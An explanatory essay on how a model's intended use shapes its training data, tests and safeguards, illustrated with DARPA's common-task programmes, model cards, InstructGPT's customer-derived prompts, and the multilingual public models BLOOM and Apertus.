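# How the choice of intended use cases steers which capabilities and safeguards a model receives

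## What an intended use is and how it reaches the model

The intended use of an AI model is what its makers, funders or customers say it is for, including the users and setting they have in mind. A hospital may want a model that reads chest X-rays for its radiologists, and a defence agency may want one that transcribes noisy radio traffic. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no single intended use, because their developers offer them for many tasks. But those developers still have particular users and work in mind when they choose which tasks to train for, which tests to run before release and which harms to guard against.

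Intended use is therefore a plausible cause when a model performs poorly, or lacks safeguards, in something people use it for every day. Other causes can produce the same gap. Telling them apart requires clear terms and an account of how a stated use affects the finished model.

### Intended use, actual use and foreseeable misuse

Engineers who write product-safety rules worked out most of the vocabulary of intended use before chatbots existed. For example, the intended use of a wooden chair is sitting, because the maker sells it for that. Its actual use is whatever people do with it, which includes sitting on it, hanging coats on it and standing on the seat to change a light bulb. Standing on the seat is also foreseeable misuse, meaning a use outside the intended one that the maker could reasonably have expected, so a sensible maker checks that the seat will hold a standing adult.

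A maker need not design a product against every misuse. In *Statement of Hal Stratton*, Stratton (2006), then chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, borrows a case from a standard digest of American liability law. A student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a high shelf, and the chair tips over. Under the digest's rule, the chair has no design defect because the misuse is so unreasonable.

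ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, similarly defines intended use by the information that comes with a product or, where there is none, by "generally understood patterns of usage". A product therefore has an intended use even if its maker doesn't state one. The European Union's AI Act has no such fallback. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in sales material, instructions and technical documents. Legal duties can depend on that wording, most visibly in medicine.

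*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a paper from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, limits "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to misuse by people acting lawfully and in good faith. It classes knowingly unlawful use as "abuse", which manufacturers can normally disregard, except in fields such as security. AI developers can hardly draw the same line, because someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is acting in bad faith but is also entirely predictable. For AI models, foreseeable misuse therefore has to include both good-faith misuse and abuse.

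### From a named task to a safeguard

An intended use begins when someone with money or authority names a task. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge called FERET because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix similarly offered a public prize for work on film recommendations. Such a task becomes researchers' target task once they accept it and start to train models for it and measure their performance on it.

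The intended use also shapes which data are collected. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes three decades at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a data centre that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped to found in 1992. Its staff gathered the speech that sponsors' tasks required rather than trying to sample human speech evenly. They began recording telephone conversations in 1995 because DARPA programmes had deadlines to meet. To meet later programme needs, they installed a satellite link for multilingual broadcast news and collected two-way radio speech full of channel noise.

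The task also determines who labels the data and what the labellers look for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a smile detector whose annotators judged how a face looked and ignored what the person felt. Those labels were good enough for finding cheerful photographs, but nobody can honestly offer the model as an emotion detector, however well it scores on smiles. With language models, people's judgements of sample answers can also shape post-training, in which developers teach a model how to respond after its initial training on large text collections.

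The intended use also affects how a model should be tested. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares asking whether a model is good to asking whether a glass is good, since a parent choosing one for a toddler and an employee pouring wine for the boss want different glasses. The choice of metric depends on the use too. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests that testers of a hiring tool may care most about recall, the share of deserving candidates the tool finds, while testers of a content filter may prefer precision, the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging. The institute also recommends testing a medical note-taking system on summaries of real consultations, because multiple-choice medical questions don't resemble the work the system will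 do.

Developers compare candidate versions on the results and release one. Their safeguards depend on a parallel line of reasoning. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or severity of harm, from leaving data out of training to filters and licence terms. ISO/IEC set out the order of the reasoning: identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then the hazards from those uses, then the size of each risk, and finally reduce the risks that are too large. An error in an early step affects the later ones. If nobody lists lonely teenagers among the likely users, nobody will estimate the risk to them or budget for reducing it. The same fault can also call for different protection in different products. Singapore AISI note that a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service bot may invent a refund policy. A company worried about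 the second will want to check answers against its own rules.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer has two candidate versions of a chatbot and expects customers to use it for coding and writing. The release score gives coding a weight of 0.6, writing 0.4 and personal advice 0. These numbers are invented.

| Task | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.6 | 70 | 80 |
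| Writing | 0.4 | 80 | 78 |
| Personal advice | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| **Release score** | | **74.0** | **79.2** |

Version A scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74. Version B scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 78 = 79.2, which is 5.2 points higher, although its personal advice is 25 points worse. Version B would still have the higher total if its advice score were zero.

If advice had only a small weight, such as 0.1, version B would still go out to customers instead of version A. When advice has weight *w* and the other two weights shrink in proportion so that all three add up to one, version B leads by 5.2 × (1 − *w*) − 25 × *w*. This lead reaches zero when *w* is about 0.17.

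The developer tested personal advice, but the advice score had no influence on the outcome. Coverage, the share of a defined set of uses, tasks or risks that at least one test addresses, was complete in this example, so surveys that count untested risks would miss the problem. A launch-blocking test, one whose failure stops a release, would have changed the result, unlike a test that the developer only tracks. With a minimum advice score of 65, for example, version B would have failed. Singapore AISI recomm
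end a similar approach, in which evaluators should name the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, then fix and retest until those failures are gone.

A floor also avoids a problem with averages that the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff raised in 2012 and that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* discusses. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or better. Points on different tasks don't mean the same thing even when they use the same scale, so there may be no single correct weight for advice in the average.

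Unweighted abilities may well improve along with the weighted ones, and nothing in the arithmetic implies that they must get worse. But when choosing a version, the developer has no reason to prefer one in which they improved.

### The common task method

The practice of funding research by naming a task and fixing a score in advance can be traced fairly precisely to criticism from John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1969 he published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, that letter and an earlier report from a committee under Pierce halted most American work on speech recognition and machine translation. Pierce complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from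 them.

In 1986, Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA that was designed to answer that complaint. All the participating groups worked on the same task, with the same training material and an automatic metric they knew in advance. NIST wrote the scoring software and published it at the start, the organisers held back the final test data for periodic contests, and the groups had to explain their methods to one another when the results came out (Liberman, 2018, *Language resources, intelligence, and community*). According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

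Some researchers complained that the testing felt like first grade. Liberman says that people who had objected to two tests a year then began testing themselves every hour, and groups without DARPA money joined in. The method worked, and many small gains added up over the decades to usable speech recognition and translation. But a task had to be scored automatically to fit the programme, so ease of measurement shaped the choice of tasks from the beginning, alongside what the Pentagon wanted.

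The demand for numbers spread from there. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA awarded grants without requiring deliverables. One of them summed up the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, have since grown from a tool for funding decisions into the main way the field judges its models.

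Many benchmarks no longer have a sponsor. The designers of GLUE, an influential set of English-language tests from 2018, collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them by criteria such as licensing, ease of using the file format and whether existing models left room for improvement. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* treats such collections as samples of convenience. It is therefore risky to infer a model's intended use from its published scores, because some of the tests originated in a customer's need and others in what a few academics could easily obtain.

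### Model cards

At a conference in January 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers write down a model's intended use in a model card, a document of a page or two that accompanies the trained model. The card's "Intended Use" section lists the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys. Their sample card for a tool that scores online comments for toxicity lists support for human moderators as an intended use and rules out fully automated moderation.

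They wanted testing to go beyond the intended use. For a model meant for one workplace, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people it may do worse on, such as children and the elderly. They describe their smile detector as particularly for younger audiences, but they still broke its errors down by age and sex. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a test restricted to the intended audience would have missed.

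A model card does little by itself to ensure that a model is used as intended. Listing a use as out of scope doesn't prevent anyone from using the model that way. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in. ISO/IEC rank information for users last among the ways to reduce risk, after safe design and protective guards, because people may not follow it.

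A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has all three fields, and its out-of-scope field now also covers potential misuse. If the maker describes the model as a general-purpose tool, it is hard to say what the out-of-scope field should contain. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2024) treats this vagueness as a risk in itself, because a developer who has not specified how and where people will use a model may struggle to work out which risks are relevant.

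### Other reasons for a missing test

In the invented example, the reason for the zero was clear because someone had written down the weights. The reason for a real gap is rarely recorded, and intended use is only one of several possible explanations. Speakers at a 2024 workshop touched on most of the others, and the National Academies published the proceedings as *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

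A test may be missing because it is too hard to build. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the workshop that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Intended use cannot explain the omission, because disabled applicants go through the same tools as everyone else. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most.

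Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier that heavily influences which assessments come first, and concepts that are hard to measure tend to cost more to assess. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind thought cheaper proxies might replace some expensive tests. Cost does little to explain why a developer would skip a cheap proxy that is available.

The result might also be embarrassing. A company that measures a flaw creates a record that journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers may later read. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that companies and regulators may understand a word like "fairness" differently, and that the possible legal consequences can thwart the assessment. This motive is the hardest to document from outside, because the best evidence would be a test that the developer ran and did not publish.

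Finally, a developer may know about a risk and judge it less urgent than a more severe one. Wallach described ranking risks by multiplying how undesirable an event is by how probable it is. In another invented example, a catastrophe rated 10,000 with a probability of 1 in 500 scores 20, while bad advice rated 10 with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 5. A small team that works through the list from the top may never get to the bad advice. That choice can be defensible, but outsiders can't tell it from neglect unless the developer publishes the ranking. Weidinger would put more weight on harm to vulnerable people and large groups, which could reverse the order.

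These explanations partly depend on intended use. The Linguistic Data Consortium's satellite link was also difficult and expensive, and it exists because a sponsor wanted the task done. "Too hard" often means too hard for the money available, and funding tends to go to intended uses. Comparing the same use over time helps separate the explanations. If a use moves from unplanned to planned and tests for it soon appear, though they are no easier to build than before, they were probably missing because the use had not been planned. This inference fails if a scandal or lawsuit came in between, because fear for the company's reputation would explain the new tests just as well.

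## InstructGPT and the customers whose requests it was trained on

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI developed from GPT-3, an earlier model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. That training made GPT-3 an unreliable assistant. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though it were continuing a random web page. InstructGPT gave a short answer about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

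On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, which outside developers use to build products on its models. The model card, which survives in a third-party copy (IC3 DevOps, *InstructGPT Model Card*), lists those developers as the intended direct users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and training in enough detail to trace how the developers' requests shaped the model.

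### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on instructions, but its customers rarely typed instructions into GPT-3. So it asked its labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, to write the first prompts (the text someone submits to a model). For some, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples.

A third group of prompts came from the uses that applicants described when they joined the API waiting list. To protect the applicants, one labeller first turned their descriptions into vague, general tasks, and the others wrote prompts to match. The applicants' stated uses went almost directly into the training data.

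OpenAI released the first InstructGPT model for testing in early 2021 and could then collect real requests that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI notified these customers that it might train on what they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues left out production traffic, the requests that customers' finished products sent to the models, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. They made this choice more for convenience than because of any view about which uses mattered. The data therefore reflect what developers tried out, and only indirectly what the users of their products wanted.

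Ouyang and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and kept at most about 200 prompts per organisation, so a very busy customer could not dominate. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts into ten uses:

| Use | Share of customer prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
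| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation covers requests such as writing a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. In closed question answering, unlike open question answering, the prompt supplies the material for the answer.

These shares describe the data for the reward model, the part of the system that learned to score answers. The data contained 40,983 customer prompts, 26,584 for training and 14,399 for checking the result. If chat made up 8.4% of both parts, there were about 3,400 chat prompts, including about 2,200 used for training. This estimate is probably close, because a separate count of prompt lengths includes 3,911 chat prompts, or 8.2% of a somewhat larger set.

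Many of these would not look like chatting to a user of a modern chatbot. The illustrative examples include a customer who wants to cancel a subscription and a sarcastic bot called Marv, both characters designed by a developer. Personal advice had no separate category, though labellers marked 3.9% of the test prompts as requests for advice. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product built entirely around conversation.

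### Three training steps

The customers' share of the prompts grew from one training step to the next.

| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning from demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| 2. Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

In the first step, labellers wrote good answers to the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The share of prompts that labellers wrote looks larger than it was, because OpenAI turned each instruction with worked examples into several training items.

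In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learned to predict their rankings. It gives each answer a score. If the preferred answer in a pair scores *r*₁ and the other scores *r*₂, training minimises

−log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer the first answer. Four ranked answers make six pairs and nine make 36, but Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs belonging to each prompt. A prompt therefore counted about equally however many answers the labeller had ranked, and the influence of each use depended on how many prompts it had.

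The third step used these scores as the reward signal for training InstructGPT. The system drew a customer prompt at random, InstructGPT answered it, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to give higher-scoring answers. This happened about 256,000 times, or roughly eight times per prompt.

What the algorithm tried to raise was the average score over customer prompts. The mix in this step was similar to the one in the table of uses, so the average comes to roughly

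0.456 × generation + 0.124 × open questions + 0.112 × brainstorming + 0.084 × chat + …,

where each word stands for the average score on that use. In the invented release decision above, somebody had written down weights for coding, writing and advice. Nobody at OpenAI needed to do that, because the weights followed from how often customers asked for each thing. A one-point gain on generation raised the total as much as a 24-point gain on extraction. The actual improvements need not have followed those proportions, since a model that gets better at one use often gets better at others too.

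Some abilities got worse. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the score for translating French into English fell from 38.9 to 24.2. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, it fell from 64.3 to 43.7. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the release, attributes such losses to training only on customer tasks and calls them an "alignment tax". OpenAI then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. Translation recovered to 34.3 and reading comprehension to 59.9, still below GPT-3. OpenAI could see and partly repair these losses because public benchmarks for both tasks existed. A similar loss in an ability that nobody had a test for would have been much harder to notice.

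### The comparison with public language tasks

To test whether customer prompts were worth using, Ouyang and colleagues also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples for each. Labellers then compared each model's answers to customer prompts with those of a baseline model trained with only the first of OpenAI's three steps. A model as good as the baseline would win half the time. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the baseline in 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN version in 29.8% and the T0 version in 26.8%.

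Ouyang and colleagues favour an explanation based on ease of measurement. People who build public datasets like tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, just as DARPA's speech programme had needed tasks with an automatic metric. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Generation and brainstorming, which are hard to score automatically, made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that public datasets contain too little variety.

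But the test suited InstructGPT. All the test prompts came from customers whose requests were absent from the training data, a sensible precaution because a model could otherwise do well by memorising what particular customers wanted. The new customers had still come to OpenAI in much the same way as the old ones, used the same Playground and mostly wanted the same kinds of help in English. A model trained on the old customers' requests would probably serve the new ones well, but that isn't evidence of how it would serve people with different needs.

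Ouyang and colleagues hired new labellers who had produced none of the training data, and the new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. They also compared the two models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. InstructGPT is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the tastes of 40 people or one style of prompt, but neither comparison included anyone from outside OpenAI's customer base.

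The baseline's result is in some ways more informative than InstructGPT's. Like the FLAN and T0 versions, the baseline was trained only on examples, and it beat both by more than two to one with about 13,000 of them. But labellers wrote nearly nine-tenths of its prompts, so the customers' own wording can't account for most of that win. The variety of the tasks probably helped. I would guess from the set-up that it also helped that the people writing the example answers worked under the same company's guidance as the people grading the results.

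### What improved and what did not

On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues describe that gain as roughly a doubling in their introduction, but as small but significant in their results. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on the benchmark than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

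The improvement in toxicity depended on the instructions. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to produce biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This pattern is what one would expect from a model that had learned above all to follow instructions.

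InstructGPT showed about as much bias as GPT-3 on two benchmarks, and somewhat more when prompted to be respectful. The benchmarks use pairs of sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she", and measure how strongly a model favours one over the other.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI gave its labellers different priorities for training and evaluation. When ranking answers for training, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about.

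OpenAI's researchers deliberately left training a model to put harmlessness first for later work, because such a model must refuse some requests, and which ones it should refuse depends on the product it is part of. It might also learn to refuse innocent requests. In the meantime, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions. The intended use may have made this easier to accept, because OpenAI reviewed developers' applications before they went live, offered content filters and monitored for misuse. These protections were outside the model, which suited a company whose direct users were developers.

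The choice of prompts also made harm harder to measure. Labellers at first judged whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the answer, especially because the prompts came from the Playground rather than from working products. Labellers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Several of these problems were too rare in answers to the customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference between models.

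Five weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse of the API often differed from what the company had feared most. It also acknowledged limitations in existing evaluations.

### Whose preferences the model follows

Ouyang and colleagues name specific people whose values InstructGPT follows, rather than claiming that it follows human values in general. The first are the labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. About three-quarters of the 19 who answered a demographic survey were under 35. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but usually only one person labelled each comparison because of the cost, which left many disagreements out of the data.

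The researchers influenced InstructGPT's training by writing the labelling instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which requests the model was trained on. These customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members came through its own employees.

Customers and the people who use their products can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. The labellers couldn't detect such a conflict, because they saw the prompt but not the product it came from.

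### Code and other languages

The choice of uses may matter less than this suggests. A model with enough general ability may do well on requests its makers never anticipated, and the mix of prompts would then make little difference.

InstructGPT offers some support for this view. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of its instruction data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true figure may be 99% or more. The data also contained little code. Yet when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 listed more story assignments. When asked what a list in a short program was for, InstructGPT gave a not quite correct explanation, while GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options.

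OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. On that account, the training taught InstructGPT to answer requests, and the model could apply this to the French it had already learned from the internet, without needing French examples from customers.

The evidence is thin, though, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure these abilities systematically. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Some of its other failures seem to come from gaps in the training prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with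 false premises.

Other results in the same paper are stronger evidence against the objection. The FLAN and T0 versions started from the same GPT-3 as InstructGPT, so they had the same general ability, but they did much worse on customers' requests. Labellers even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion, which should have won easily if general ability were all that mattered.

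These comparisons change many things at once, including the instructions, example answers and training method. None varies only the share of chat or code, so they can't show how much a use suffers from having 8% of the prompts instead of 46%. They do show that general ability needs suitable training to become useful. For French and code, the choice of uses more certainly affected measurement, since OpenAI had only a few encouraging examples for them, compared with thousands of test prompts for its customers' main requests.

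### What later developers disclose

Repeating this exercise for newer models would be useful, but their makers publish much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked the same ten questions about each, including who chose the objectives, how the developers ranked them when they conflicted and where the prompts came from.

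The stated objectives of all six families are some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, a trio that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 partly because it was simple and memorable. For half of the families, the documents don't say who chose the objectives. Few documents explain what should happen when two objectives conflict. Meta did so for Llama 2, telling the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

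Chalkidis found the selection of prompts poorly documented. For an early Claude project, Anthropic let contractors raise any topic that interested them, and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts for Llama 2. Google wrote only that it had aimed to cover safety policies and use cases for Gemini 1.5, without listing the uses. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI gave no further information about how it selected prompts. Chalkidis misreads the InstructGPT paper in wondering how OpenAI could have collected preferences from customers without training them. Customers supplied the prompts, and trained labellers ranked the answers.

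Most of the detailed information dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis allows that commercial secrecy may be one reason, but gives more weight to three others: newer documents focus on reasoning and other new capabilities, the companies may have had little new to say about human feedback, and models now generate much of the training data. This use of generated data changes what companies would need to disclose, because a list of customers' requests explains less about a model that learned largely from another model's answers.

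Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. They had rewritten many indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The new indicators include whether a company trains on usage data and what instructions it gives its data workers, and Ouyang and colleagues had described both in 2022.

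Two laws, California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, call for public information about training data, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A general description of the data could still leave out how a developer chose its prompts and how it told people to rank the answers. Outside auditors don't always examine these choices either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases for information about the initial training on large text collections, but excluded instruction tuning and preference data.

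## BLOOM and Apertus, publicly funded models built for many languages

OpenAI's customers shaped InstructGPT, and nearly all of them wrote in English. Governments and universities have sometimes paid for language models meant to serve people and languages that companies have less reason to serve. An international group of volunteers trained one such model, BLOOM, on a French state supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss public institutions released another, Apertus, in 2025. Both teams published enough detail to show where they put their effort.

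### How volunteers chose BLOOM's languages

BLOOM began when GENCI, the French body that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, granted computing time to BigScience, a collaboration that grew out of the company Hugging Face and the French language-research community. Over 1,200 people eventually registered with BigScience. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for the project in *BLOOM*: only rich organisations could afford to train large language models, and most of those models learned mainly from English.

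BLOOM's organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to work on the data. On the advice of language communities, they then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could add another language if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing of its text. This rule was meant to protect quality, because software that sorts web pages by language makes mistakes that a speaker would notice. The final list therefore depended partly on who volunteered, and it includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese.

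Participants identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The computing grant called for more text than this, so the team took 38% of the corpus from a general web crawl. The result was 1.61 terabytes:

| Text | Size (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
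| Programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| 20 other languages | 310 | 19% |
| 22 African languages | 0.4 | 0.03% |

Nearly half of BLOOM's 46 languages are African, but they make up almost none of its training text. The text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, totals 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella.

BLOOM did not work well in every language on the list. On a test that compares machine translations with human ones, it scored 20.5 from English into Swahili but only 2.6 into Yoruba. Yet it translated well from Galician, which is not in the corpus but closely resembles Portuguese. The number of languages a developer lists is therefore a poor guide to whom the model can serve.

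### What BLOOM's training and tests left out

After the main training, BigScience fine-tuned a version called BLOOMZ on 83 datasets with instructions, covering 16 kinds of task such as summarisation, translation and question answering. These datasets extended the collection used to train T0, one of two collections that OpenAI had tried on GPT-3 and found a poor match for its customers' requests. The T0 collection also excluded harmful content, so it could teach a model little about how to respond to a harmful request. BLOOMZ's training had no equivalent of the rankings that OpenAI's labellers made to teach InstructGPT what people prefer.

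BigScience may have left out preference training partly because it wanted a model that researchers could study. But timing is probably a better explanation. OpenAI published its method for training on preferences only in 2022, and before ChatGPT it wasn't clear how many people wanted to talk to a model. Three years later, the Apertus team had a similar public purpose and did train its model on preferences.

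BigScience trained BLOOM on as much code as Spanish text. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, BLOOM solved 15.5% at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, an open model trained on English and code, solved 15.4% with about a ninth as many parameters. Spreading the training over 46 languages may have weakened BLOOM's coding, although the two models differ in other ways.

BLOOM's bias tests covered only English and French. Le Scao and colleagues wanted such tests for all of the model's languages but noted that very little material existed for building them, so the difficulty of building tests explains the gap better than intended use does. They were more thorough about carbon emissions, and even counted those from manufacturing the hardware. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that developers' reporting on carbon emissions was declining.

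### Licence terms as a safeguard

The main protection against misuse that Le Scao and colleagues describe is a licence that lets anyone use BLOOM free of charge but sets 13 restrictions on how they use it. BigScience based these restrictions on its ethical charter and on the intended uses and limitations in BLOOM's model card, so a statement of intended use became a legal condition. The terms also cover models derived from BLOOM, for example by training it further or by training another model on its outputs.

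Such terms may deter a company or a hospital, whose lawyers read licences, but they will do little to stop an anonymous fraudster. OpenAI could monitor requests to InstructGPT because they passed through its computers, but BigScience can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. To enforce the licence, it would have to discover the misuse, identify the user and pay for a lawyer, which would be difficult for a volunteer project.

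The Apertus team separated the model's licence from its rules on use. Its models carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a download page for version 1.5, which came out in July 2026. The page records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates to those who deploy the model. The updates may prove more useful than the agreement, because the team can warn users about newly found faults. But Apache 2.0 also lets people pass on copies, and someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see the policy.

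### What Apertus's purpose paid for

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Apertus project with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. The main training run used about 6 million GPU-hours on CSCS's Alps supercomputer. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, set out to correct existing open models' disregard for content owners' rights and their poor coverage of languages. EPFL described the model as "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" in its launch statement, *Apertus*. When version 1.5 came out, one of the project's leaders said that Apertus was not about competing with private companies' frontier models (CSCS, 2026).

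Concern for content owners led the Apertus team to filter its data using robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in place on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to pages going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as usable. To protect privacy, the team used software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, a method that leaves names and home addresses in place.

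The team also tried to stop the models from reciting their training text by using a method called the Goldfish objective. A fixed rule uses the preceding 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to determine whether the model learns to predict the next one. The same tokens are skipped in every identical copy of a passage, so the model never learns all of it. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. On average, the models recited them no better than passages they had never seen. The clearest failures were 22 of 10,672 passages, from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These texts appear on the web in many layouts, and a different line break changes which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from one copy what it skipped in another.

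The team post-trained Apertus only on data with permissive licences. In a trial on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, this filter lowered the average score over 13 benchmarks from 0.466 to 0.435. (Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the averages as 0.443 and 0.417, but those are the scores on a single bias benchmark.) Two versions of MMLU, a knowledge test, account for the whole net loss, because gains and losses on the other 11 benchmarks cancelled out. The filter therefore seems to have lowered performance less than the average suggests, at least at this stage of training.

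Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Post-training covered 149 languages, but very unevenly. Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, got 46,170 examples, while all African languages together got 7,339. Romansh got so many partly because dictionaries could easily supply many of the examples, but one would also expect a Swiss project to emphasize it.

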